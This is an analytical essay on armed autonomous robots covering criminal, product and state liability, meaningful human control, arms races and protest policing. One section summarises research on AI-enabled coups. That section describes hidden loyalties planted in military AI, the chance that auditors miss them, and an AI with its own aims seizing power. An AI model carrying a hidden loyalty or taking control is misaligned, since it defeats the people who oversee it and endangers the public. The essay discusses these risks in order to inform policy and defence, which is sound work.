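Robillard (2017) argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent, because a machine is responsible for its decisions if they are genuine, and the people behind it are responsible if they are not. But children make genuine decisions before they are fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller discuss the 1993 murder of a toddler by two ten-year-old boys in England, and accept that perhaps nobody was fully responsible for his death. They deny only that such a gap can arise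 when adults have handed out the weapons.

Sparrow's argument doesn't show that autonomous weapons are always wrong to use, since the person who sent the robot can be blamed for choosing badly, though convicting that person is much harder.

### A robot shoots a man who is surrendering

Suppose a captain sends a humanoid robot to clear a building and allows it to fire at any armed person without human approval. A sergeant switches it on at the door and watches the video. Upstairs, a man drops his rifle and steps into the corridor with his hands up, holding a phone. The software labels the phone a pistol, and the robot kills him within half a second. The captain had read a test report in which this model failed to recognise a surrender in three of 200 trials.

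By law, the robot should have spared him, but that doesn't mean anyone committed a crime.

To convict the sergeant of a war crime, prosecutors would have to prove intent. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), this normally means that the accused wanted the death or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Three failures in 200 trials are far too few to prove either. Human Rights Watch also concludes that a person would be directly guilty only if they deployed the robot intending to commit a crime. The sergeant might be guilty if there had been time to see the raised hands and deliberately let the robot fire, but half a second was too short to react.

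In its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), the ICC Office of the Prosecutor proposed applying the usual principles, including proof of a guilty mind, when the use of AI results in a crime. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, one critic, Carpenter, argued that this doesn't deal with cases where AI leaves no human responsible. In the final policy, as summarised by the American Society of International Law, the Office recognises a need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility.

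The captain could face a charge of command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Prosecutors must prove that a subordinate committed a crime and that the captain had effective control, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps. Human Rights Watch sees obstacles at every stage. It argues that the robot committed no crime because it had no intent, that nobody can usefully punish it, and that the captain could not have stopped such a fast shot.

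What the captain knew would also be disputed. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper about cyber weapons, discusses the UN Yugoslavia tribunal's case against Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The appeal judges ruled that carelessness was not enough for guilt. The commander must have had information that put him on notice of crimes, and knowing about just any risk, "however low", did not count. The ICC's treaty also covers military commanders who "should have known". Three failures in 200 trials might meet that standard, but the ICC has never tried a case like this.

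Civilian superiors, such as a minister or the head of a security company, would be harder to convict. Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, prosecutors must prove that the superior knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

After a second killing, prosecutors would have a stronger case that the captain knew of the danger. A captain who learns why the man died and sends the same robot into the next building without repairs will find it hard to plead ignorance. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's record would also serve as a warning about others of the same model. It should if they run the same software, because they probably have the same fault.

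Lawmakers could remove some of these obstacles. *New Court, Same Division* proposes making a commander's failure a separate offence instead of a way of sharing guilt for a subordinate's crime. Lawmakers could write such a law to cover unlawful killings by robots too. Prosecution currently depends heavily on the country. The United States, Russia and China haven't joined the ICC. Case Matrix Network's *ICL Guidelines Command Responsibility* found that, of the court's 123 members at the time, at least 16 had put all or many of the ICC treaty's requirements for military commanders into national law, and at least 50 others had some related provisions.

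The captain may still have broken the law without committing a war crime. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that commanders' duties under humanitarian law go further than the ICC's definitions of crimes. An army can also discipline an officer for carelessness, which is probably the most realistic outcome.

### Suing the manufacturer

The dead man's family could sue the company that made the robot. They would need to prove that a defect caused his death, meaning either that this robot departed from its design or that the design was unreasonably dangerous.

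Human Rights Watch examined how such a case would go in the United States, where suing is comparatively easy, and found several obstacles. Courts had traditionally applied the rules on manufacturing defects to physical faults rather than software. A civilian's death doesn't prove that a weapon malfunctioned, since the law permits some civilian deaths. That argument would be weaker here, because the robot aimed at a man who was legally protected from attack. But the family would still need experts to show whether the fault lay in the training data, the design or the captain's settings, and the government could withhold the software as a state secret.

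Even if the family proved a defect, they would probably lose. As of 2015, a US military contractor was immune if the government had approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company hadn't hidden a danger it knew about. Contractors were also immune from claims arising from combat. US courts applied the combat rule to protect the maker of the air-defence weapon that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people.

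Product law is changing. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 European Union directive that requires courts, when deciding whether a product is defective, to consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive helps with the problem of software, but it doesn't affect the American immunities.

### What the state owes

The claim against the state is much stronger in principle, because nobody has to prove what any individual intended. Malik and colleagues explain that the conduct of a state's own organs, including its army, counts as the state's conduct. If the army sent the robot, it makes no difference whether a soldier or software chose the target. The dead man's government would have to show that the army fielded the robot and that the killing broke international law. Human Rights Watch accepts that it would be fairly easy to assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon.

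The claim is more likely to fail because no court can hear it. One government can usually take another to an international court only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. If a government's robot kills one of its own citizens, other governments may be unwilling to bring a case. If the families sue in the courts of the state responsible, that state is often immune. US courts dismissed the suits against the government over Iran Air 655 because the warship had been engaged in combat. Iran brought its own case at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The families had waited eight years, and the payment depended on a government willing to pursue the claim.

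States could also avoid responsibility by giving robots to a militia. Malik and colleagues note that a stricter test of state responsibility applies to groups outside the state, and that financing, equipping and even choosing targets for such a group has not been enough to meet it. The victims might then have no practical claim against either the militia or its sponsor.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty. Human Rights Watch thinks that payments without a finding of fault would compensate victims but wouldn't deter or condemn anyone. It seems right about condemnation but too pessimistic about deterrence. A government that has to pay for each wrongful death has a financial reason to buy safer robots, although a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war.

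### How often people answer for such deaths now

People who kill civilians or prisoners are rarely punished, and that record is the right comparison for killings by robots. For Human Rights Watch, the main difference between a soldier and a robot is that prosecutors have a person to charge when a soldier shoots a surrendering man.

The best public evidence concerns American air strikes. In 2021 The New York Times published Pentagon assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State. None of the records it obtained included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and fewer than a dozen condolence payments had followed. Some of the reports were probably wrong, and some deaths were lawful, so not every report describes an unpunished crime.

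After two strikes that it admitted were mistakes, the United States charged nobody with a crime. In 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members and offered $6,000 for each death. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon punished nobody.

Courts sometimes convict soldiers for killings at close range. In 2011 a British marine, Alexander Blackman, shot a badly wounded Taliban fighter in Afghanistan. A court martial convicted him of murder in 2013, and an appeal court later reduced the conviction to manslaughter. The crucial evidence was a video from another marine's helmet camera, which police found by chance. Such killings often never reach a court. Many US troops surveyed in Iraq in 2006 would not commit to reporting a comrade for killing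 an innocent civilian.

Pilots rarely face punishment for unlawful killings now, so replacing them with software would remove little threat of punishment. Replacing infantry soldiers would remove more, because soldiers who shoot prisoners sometimes go to prison. Armed ground robots and humanoids would mostly do the work of infantry. Even if accountability stayed as it is now, that wouldn't be enough to guarantee security.

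### What event logs could add

A robot can store its camera footage and record how the software labelled each person, which settings applied, who chose them and when anyone pressed a button. Investigators would then have better evidence about the death of the man in the corridor than they have for most victims of war. They could see his raised hands, the "pistol" label and the half second before the shot.

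*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which examines responsibility for civilian harm by human-AI teams, lists four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. The barriers are that no one seems responsible when so many people contribute to a computer system, people accept bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it. Good logs help with the first three because they can show that a captain chose the settings, that engineers knew about a bug, and that a person made the decision the computer carried out, but they don't make a company liable if the law protects it.

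Logs can also make a commander's guilt easier to prove. If a robot reports after every mission how often it fired at people it later classified as unarmed, the commander has the kind of information that the judges in the Blaškić case required. This gives armies a reason to record little or leave the reports unread, so any duty to keep logs should come with a duty to review them.

Commanders could also leave a record of what they authorised. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that they issue directives in advance, to link them legally to a machine operating far away or long afterwards. A directive such as "hold fire if anyone's hands are empty or raised" would let a court distinguish a captain who gave a lawful order from one who didn't consider that people might surrender.

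A log can show that the software labelled the phone a pistol, but often not why. An explosion may destroy the log, and the army that owns it may alter it or keep it secret. Evidence that stays inside the army can't reassure the people living near its robots. Sending a sealed copy to an outside body would help, if the law allowed one to receive it. Malik and colleagues propose notifying legislative oversight bodies of particular autonomous cyber operations. They examined six such bodies, in Australia, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notice. The rules for robots might be different.

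A fault can sometimes be fixed without finding someone to blame. Air accident investigators look for causes without trying to establish guilt, and airlines and manufacturers act on their findings. This works partly because the investigators are independent and publish their reports. An army could use the same method for robots, though witnesses might speak less freely if prosecutors could use their statements.

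### Blame without control

Many armies promise that a person will approve each attack, but Sparrow doubted in 2007 that human approval would settle who is responsible for an unlawful killing. A pilot may rely on software that turns radar signals into icons marked "friend" or "foe", and if an icon is wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame.

Suppose the robot in the building had needed the sergeant's approval. During the assault, robots send the sergeant one picture every ten seconds for ten minutes. Each shows a person in a red box labelled "armed". The sergeant approves them all, including one of the man with the phone, cropped so tightly that his other hand isn't visible. The log now shows that the sergeant authorised an unlawful killing. It may not show that the captain set the pace, that an engineer chose how to crop the pictures, or that officers had criticised the sergeant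 the week before for being slow.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a way to measure how much such a person contributes. The human's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the machine did. If the sergeant approves every recommendation, the machine's output fully predicts the outcome, so the sergeant has a share of zero despite being present for every decision. If the software recommends firing at half the people it sees and the sergeant rejects one recommendation in ten, the share is about 24 per cent. The share measures influence rather than good judgement, since a sergeant who rejected one in ten at random would get the same score.

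The researcher Madeleine Elish calls nominal approvers "moral crumple zones" because they can take the blame in a way that protects the company or the commanders, as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers. *Bad, mad, and cooked* draws a lesson for the armed forces from the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

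There was some basis for blaming the driver, who could have braked. A sergeant who has ten seconds to review a cropped picture has less chance to prevent a death. A fair inquiry would establish how much time the sergeant had, what the picture showed, and whether refusing was a realistic option. If the sergeant had too little time, too poor a picture or no realistic way to refuse, punishment would leave the settings, the software and the pace of approvals unchanged for the next attack on a building.

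## Who would command the robots, and against whom

Accurate robots and fair courts would not keep people safe if whoever commanded the robots had other aims. A worldwide guarantee therefore depends on who owns the robots. Many rival states could own them, as some already do, or one force could hold them all on everyone's behalf. A government could also use them against its own people.

### Rival armies and the security dilemma

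A state that buys weapons for its own safety usually alarms its neighbours. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect the shipping it depended on, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain feared an invasion.

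Suppose a government buys 1,000 armed robots to guard its border. The neighbouring government can count them but can't be sure what the first government will order them to do next year, so it buys 1,000 as well. Neither government wanted a war, but both countries are now poorer and no safer.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking. If 50 extra robots are enough to offset a neighbour's 100, the neighbour needs only 25 more to offset those 50, and the race ends after the two sides have added about 200 robots in total. If it takes 120 robots to offset 100, each purchase is larger than the last until one side runs out of money.

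It also helps if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A gun turret fixed to a bunker can't be used to invade another country. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) finds no clear line between offensive and defensive weapons, but treats the ability to move as a core capability of offensive ones. Armed ground robots can move, and a software update could turn a border patrol into an invasion force without any change visible to satellites. The supplies needed for a long advance would still give some warning.

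### Whether robots favour attack or defence

In Ukraine, drones have so far mostly helped whichever side is defending. They dominate a zone 20 to 50 kilometres deep in which massed armoured vehicles can't survive, according to the Hoover Institution. Aerial drones account for most of this effect, but the machine-gun robot that guarded a crossroads for 45 days suggests that ground robots can defend too.

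Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on autonomous weapons, gives further reasons in *Swords and Shields*. Defensive weapons should be cheaper because they don't have to move and their designers know the ground where they will be used. Defenders can also change their surroundings to confuse an attacker's software. The Uran-9 combat robot that Russia sent to Syria struggled to spot enemies more than two kilometres away and couldn't use its sensors or weapons while moving. These faults hamper an attacker much more than a guard.

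Aerial drones can destroy a trench, but they can't occupy it or carry enough supplies for an advance. James Chaney, a US Army officer who works on robotics, argues in Modern War Institute's *Aerial Drones Change How Wars Are Fought* that ground robots could do both and let armies advance again. One American transport robot carries about 450 kilograms and runs for up to 72 hours without resupply. Attackers can also afford to lose many ground robots, since a Ukrainian brigade can buy 77 for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle.

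Defence seems to have the advantage for now. Robots have captured individual positions in Ukraine, but by Russian accounts the largest robot assault, near Lyman, failed.

That could change as fleets grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) that larger numbers on both sides tend to help the attacker at first and the defender later. On a 100-kilometre border where each defending robot can cover one kilometre, 20 robots on each side would leave 80 kilometres unguarded, and all 20 attackers could slip through. With 60 on each side, 40 kilometres would be unguarded and all 60 attackers could slip through. With 100 on each side, there would be no gaps. Real attackers could still mass at one point and break through, so sealing the border would take more than 100 defenders.

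Predictions about whether a new weapon will favour attack or defence have a poor record. Before 1914, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders. Governments expected a short war that would reward whoever struck first, and Jervis argues that this belief added to the pressure to attack. Leaders who wrongly believe that robots favour attack could feel the same pressure. Armies also use many new technologies together, which makes the combined effect even harder to predict, according to a review for ISSF, a security studies forum.

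Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, notes that a clear advantage for defence encourages every state to buy defensive weapons, so a peaceful state can't prove its intentions by buying them. In a model by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states are best off when defence is strong, but once the advantage for attack passes a certain point, increasing it further makes them better off again. The model measures the welfare of states, which can differ greatly from the safety of their people.

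### When mutual deterrence would hold

Rivals can sometimes keep the peace even when neither can defend itself. Attacking a nuclear power makes no sense if enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. For robot armies to deter each other in this way, enough robots would have to survive a surprise attack, including one on their software and communications, and still be able to reach something the attacker valued. The attacker would have to know this beforehand and expect the victim to find out who was responsible.

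Cheap robots scattered across a country would be hard to destroy all at once, which would give a rival less reason to attack them. But if a rival thought it could disable the whole fleet through a shared software fault, it would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

An attacker that fights with robots is harder to deter because losing machines hurts a government so little. An effective deterrent has to threaten land, factories or people instead. Robot armies could then keep the peace much as nuclear weapons do, by threatening civilians, who would be safe only while deterrence worked. People in countries too poor to buy robots would not have even that protection.

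### One force for the whole world

If every state gave up its army and a single world force of armed robots had orders to stop any attack on anyone, wars between states and the security dilemma would end because no state would have the means to fight a war. The force could also intervene in massacres that governments now ignore. No such force exists, but the thought experiment shows what a worldwide guarantee would involve.

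The philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for such an arrangement in *Leviathan* (1651), though for individuals rather than states. Without a common power to restrain them, people have good reason to fear one another, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". They therefore agree among themselves to obey a sovereign, who promises nothing in return and whom they may not depose. Hobbes thought that even a bad sovereign was better than civil war.

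Hobbes's sovereign, however, needed people. In *Behemoth*, a history of the English Civil War, Hobbes wrote that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". A king loses most of his power when his soldiers stop obeying him. Hobbes also held that subjects may resist someone who comes to kill them, and that their duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them. The commander of a robot army would depend far less on anyone's opinion, and a right to resist that army would be of little practical use.

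John Locke objected to absolute rulers in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), mocking the idea that people guard against polecats and foxes "but are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Someone who never agreed to the world force, can't appeal against it and can't leave its territory is safe only as long as its commander wishes. Human security includes safety from repression, so a year without violence would not by itself make that person secure.

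A supporter of Hobbes could reply that the residents of El Fasher would gladly have accepted a robot guard without a vote. That is probably true, and it is a strong argument for a short rescue. A permanent force is different because its commanders change. If a new commander takes over every ten years and each has a 5 per cent chance of being a tyrant, the chance of at least one tyrant in a century is about 40 per cent. In a world of many states, people can flee from a tyrant and other countries can resist. A tyrant in command of a world robot force would face no rival able to stop it and would have no soldiers who might refuse orders.

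Governments could divide control of the robots, for example by requiring several countries to approve each operation. This would make abuse harder, but it would also make rescue harder, as vetoes in the UN Security Council often do now. The UN Charter of 1945 provided for states to make troops available to the Council, but states never made the necessary agreements.

Creating the force would also be dangerous. Jervis points out that when one state becomes almost impossible to hurt, other states can do little to influence its behaviour, so they become fearful and arm themselves. A government that expected the new force to be irresistible in five years might attack it before then.

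### Soldiers who refuse

A ruler who wants to crush a protest has traditionally needed thousands of people to obey. Each of them can refuse, desert, miss on purpose or warn the crowd. Robots would reduce the number of people who have to obey, which would weaken this limit on tyranny.

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and party militia, but some militia members had refused to take part. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party leader, asked Berlin for instructions. He received no clear answer in time and told the forces to hold back, a month before the Berlin Wall fell.

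Nobody gave an order to shoot in Leipzig, but the refusals mattered because they gave the leaders reason to doubt that such an order would work. The size of the crowd and the lack of Soviet support for a crackdown probably mattered too.

In Beijing that spring, China's leaders ordered tens of thousands of soldiers to suppress pro-democracy protests. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. A video of his secret 1990 trial appeared online in November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Xu told the court that the students were mixed in with the public. Newser's *Secret Trial Video Shows General Who Balked Over Tiananmen* (2025) reports that he also wanted to avoid bloodshed and did not want to become "a sinner in history". The leadership replaced him, and his army took part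 in the assault of 3–4 June, in which troops killed at least hundreds of people.

One general's refusal did not stop the army from clearing Tiananmen Square in 1989. But the army's first attempt to enter Beijing, in May, had failed after residents surrounded its trucks and pleaded with the soldiers. A column of robots ordered to keep moving might have reached the square two weeks earlier.

A ruler with obedient soldiers doesn't need robots to commit a massacre. Robots would make the most difference to a ruler whose soldiers are wavering, which is when the soldiers' refusal is most likely to save lives.

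Robots still need people to operate and repair them, and these people can also refuse orders, but there may be far fewer of them. A Ukrainian general quoted by the Lowy Institute thinks ground robots could eventually reduce the need for front-line infantry by up to 80 per cent. Ukraine wants this because it is short of soldiers, but the same reduction would help a dictator. If 80 technicians could do the work of the 8,000 people assembled in Leipzig, the ruler could choose all 80 for their loyalty.

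Armies sometimes overthrow elected governments, so soldiers' ability to disobey can endanger democracy. Robots that obeyed only lawful civilian authorities could make coups harder. They would need software that could recognise a lawful authority, and safeguards against anyone who tried to change that software.

### Robots at a protest

Police may use force only when necessary and in proportion to the threat. In its 2025 analysis, Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to apply these rules at a protest. Peaceful marchers may shove, cover their faces or carry mock weapons to make a point, and violent counter-protesters may be standing next to them. A human officer can talk to people and calm them down, while someone facing a robot might panic and look more threatening.

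The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major human rights treaty, has concluded that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly".

Some of Human Rights Watch's claims about what machines will never be able to do look weaker as AI improves. Current models can hold a conversation and interpret much of what happens in a video, though this doesn't show that they could safely police a crowd.

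Robots could also deter protest through fear, even if they worked well. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who warns that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they rarely used it. People may also stay at home because a robot's cameras could identify them and their families. Police have already used drones to record protesters in France, Hong Kong and elsewhere. The more accurately a robot could identify the organisers of a march, the more useful it would be to a government that wanted to silence them.

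### Seizing power with AI

The same loss of reluctant helpers could make it easier to take power illegally. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could replace many of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state could order military AI systems that are loyal to him or her personally instead of to the law.
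- Someone involved in building the systems could hide a secret loyalty in them, which would take effect only after armies had come to depend on them.
- A small group could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup that nobody else could match.

The attacker could be a company rather than a government. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's hypothetical scenarios, a robotics firm attacks a foreign country without permission, and its own government then tries to bring it under control by force.

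Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power. Several independent bodies should also have access to the strongest models, so that no group has a monopoly.

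These measures would make a secret plot harder, but a president could suspend many of them openly by declaring an emergency. Auditors may also miss a loyalty that a skilled designer has hidden. Using several suppliers costs more, but it also makes one software fault less likely to disable every robot.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that human plotters might not keep the power they seized. The plotters would have to trust AI to take control, with few people left to keep it in check, so an AI with its own aims could more easily take over instead.

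No known ground-robot force could carry out such a coup today. Most of Ukraine's robots still each need a trained operator, and a coup would also need the cooperation of the people who run ministries, power stations and banks. The danger will grow if software takes over those jobs as well.

### Militias, criminals and the limits of a body

A state that builds armed robots can't assume that only states will have them. Building a nuclear weapon takes a government's resources, but Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, warn that any motivated group could build a mobile weapon from commercial parts and freely available designs. The Islamic State has used commercial drones in attacks for about a decade. Ukrainian companies put open-source flight software in their attack drones, which shows how easily civilian work can be put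 to military use.

Robot hardware is harder to spread than software. A militia that obtained a targeting program could make 1,000 copies in minutes for almost nothing. Buying 1,000 robots to run it would cost about $24 million, based on the Hoover Institution's figure of about $24,000 for a Ukrainian ground vehicle. The militia would also need batteries, ammunition, spare parts, mechanics and somewhere to hide it all.

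Armed robots' need for fuel and ammunition also limits the damage they can do. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) compare a single armed robot that escapes human control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of both. A cyber weapon needs neither and can copy itself.

Cheap commercial humanoids weaken this limit. In 2025, the Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid for about $6,000, a twenty-fifth of a Phantom's price. If such machines become common in homes and warehouses, criminals could buy them without attracting attention and repair them with ordinary spare parts. Civilian customers would already have paid for the factories and much of the research.

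Some manufacturers, such as Boston Dynamics, forbid customers to arm their general-purpose robots, but gangs are unlikely to comply. For now, the robots' physical limits are a better safeguard. Small humanoids carry only a few kilograms and run for an hour or two, so most criminals would find a gun or an aerial drone more useful.

### Captured and hacked robots

An enemy who captures a robot gains the machine and can also study its software, and a weakness in one machine may exist in every other machine of the same model. Owners can reduce this risk by encrypting the software and by using different designs in different units, but that makes the fleet more expensive to maintain.

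Robots can also be dangerous to their owners without being captured. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examined a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, and found that it sent data to its manufacturer. In a demonstration, the researchers installed an AI program on the robot that found weaknesses in the manufacturer's computer systems and prepared attacks on them. They concluded that only AI can defend against such threats, but one demonstration can't prove that. Still, a police force that bought such robots could be bringing the manufacturer's cameras and microphones into its stations.

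Weaknesses can also enter through shared code. Righetti and Boulanin describe how unknown people tried to hide a backdoor in a program distributed with Linux. Most users of a popular open-source robotics system admit that they invest too little in security.

The damage from a successful hack depends on how many robots share a command system. If many states own robots of different designs, a hacker might take over one country's fleet while the others can still resist. A hacker who took over a single world force would control the only army on Earth.

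## What rules and human control could secure

Dividing armed robots among many owners limits what one hacker or tyrant could seize, but each owner must still control its own. Most proposals for regulating these robots start from the principle that a person must control the use of force. Governments disagree about how much control is enough and whether a treaty should require it.

### What counts as meaningful human control

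The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If doctors open a clinic in a building that a robot is about to attack, that is a reason to hold fire, and the attack has to stop.
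2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for the results.

The "system" includes the people and procedures around the machine. Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and approval alone would not satisfy either one, since the person might simply press a button whenever a light comes on. The tracing condition is meant to prevent a responsibility gap by ensuring in advance that somebody can answer for what the machine does.

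The definition sets no threshold for how well the system must respond or how much the person must understand, so two experts could apply it to the same robot and disagree. Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, offers a more practical test. It requires that people can foresee what an AI system will do, choose a suitable action in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used.

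The American standard is looser. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. This allows flexibility, which is useful because a crew shooting down missiles needs a different kind of control from a patrol in a market. But an army that decides for itself what is appropriate can also lower the standard when a war goes badly.

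The two standards overlap in practice. Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain's defence ministry uses the same phrase but says it will achieve it through "context-appropriate human involvement", which sounds much like the American wording.

### An operator with 20 seconds for each target

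Suppose software proposes targets for armed robots in a besieged town, and an operator approves or rejects one every 20 seconds. In 2024, the magazine +972 quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to check every target independently.

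In an invented example, an operator who spends 20 seconds on each proposed attack reviews 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. If 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong and the operator catches 30 per cent of the errors, about 50 wrongful attacks go ahead. At four minutes per proposal, the operator reviews only 120, of which six are wrong. If the operator catches 80 per cent of those errors, about one wrongful attack goes ahead. Slowing down can help because the operator checks each target better and the force carries out fewer attacks.

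The fast version probably fails the tracking condition. If the picture doesn't show that a man is surrendering, and the operator has no time to ask anyone, the surrender can't affect the decision. The tracing condition is easier to meet, since a captain who set the pace and knows the software's error rate could answer for the results. The operator, who may know neither the error rate nor the source of the data, probably could not.

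What counts as an "appropriate" level of operator judgment depends on the target. Twenty seconds may be plenty of time to assess an incoming missile but seems far too short to assess a person in a town. The directive sets no minimum time, so a commander could argue either that twenty seconds is enough or that it isn't.

The directive also requires less scrutiny of this arrangement than of an autonomous weapon. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, which means it doesn't need the special approval of senior officials. An army could therefore avoid the directive's strictest review by adding a person who approves almost everything. By July 2025, Nadibaidze and colleagues had consulted 47 experts, including lawyers, engineers and military personnel. The practices drawn from their answers include a warning against reducing human decisions to "a veto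 or nominal approval".

### Robots in a sealed area for an hour

Now suppose soldiers seal off an abandoned rail yard. Scouts and drones find no civilians inside, and the commander releases ten robots for an hour, allowing them to attack armoured vehicles without further approval. These robots are autonomous weapons, but people arguably control them better than the hurried operator controls each shot in the town. The commander had time to check the facts, knows how the robots performed in tests, and chose a place where almost any armoured vehicle is a lawful target. This case plausibly meets both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions.

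Human control becomes much weaker if the commander tells the robots to attack anyone carrying a weapon. After that order, a fighter may drop his rifle or a family may come out of a cellar. The robots must then recognise the reason to hold fire themselves, or someone must be watching and able to stop them. If jamming has cut the link to that person, only the robots' software can prevent the deaths.

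In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Brennan Deveraux (2026) argues that the debate focuses too much on what happens after someone activates a weapon. In his view, people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Planning by trained and certified staff would therefore count as appropriate human judgment.

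The rail yard supports part of this argument, since the most important decisions there come before the robots' release. But "always" is too strong, because by the same reasoning an army would still control a landmine that killed a farmer ten years after the war. Deveraux does not treat planning as enough, and also wants limits on the types of target and situation, investigations when a mission goes wrong, and possibly a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety.

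Under the US directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The officials approve a type of weapon and its intended uses, but they don't have to approve each use at a specific time and place. Deveraux considers the policy's main gap to be its lack of guidance on how to use the weapons.

### The limits on offer

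The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed in 2021 that governments ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The bans would cover those that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately understand, predict and explain. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. Rules would limit the area and duration of their use and the number of attacks, and a person would supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off.

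These limits would supplement testing and legal review, which many armed forces already carry out. Each addresses a different failure.

| Limit | Failure it helps prevent | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No targeting of people | Software takes a civilian or a surrendering soldier for a fighter | Software takes a bus for an army truck, or kills people standing near a tank |
| Bounds on area and duration | A robot strays, or keeps attacking after civilians return | An error inside the area in the first minute |
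| Predictable effects | A robot learns dangerous behaviour in the field | Rival robots, each predictable alone, provoke each other |
| Power to call off an attack | An attack continues after someone notices a mistake | The robot kills within half a second, or jamming blocks the order |
| Testing | Common faults in conditions the testers thought of | Very rare faults and new enemy tricks |
| Legal review | An army adopts a weapon that it can't use lawfully | A commander uses a lawful weapon unlawfully |

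A ban on letting software target people would probably prevent more wrongful killings than any other rule, because it removes the judgement that software is worst at. It would also greatly limit how robots could protect people. A robot guarding a refugee camp from men with machetes could shoot only if a person selected each target, so every guarded camp would need operators and a working communications link. These limits seem acceptable while nobody has shown that software can reliably tell attackers from the people they are attacking.

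Limiting both the area and the duration of a mission can greatly reduce the risk to civilians, because the effects of the two limits multiply. Suppose a civilian wanders into each square kilometre of an evacuated zone once every ten hours on average. A robot that covers one square kilometre for one hour has roughly a 10 per cent chance of meeting a civilian. A force that covers 20 square kilometres for a week would meet about 336 civilians. Short missions also force commanders to recheck their information before sending the robots back.

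An order to call off an attack works only if it reaches the weapon. The Pentagon's directive partly makes up for this by requiring a weapon to end its attack, or get further input from an operator, if it can't complete the attack within the time and area the commander intended. A robot can follow a time limit even when jamming has cut its link, though an enemy could then wait for the time to run out.

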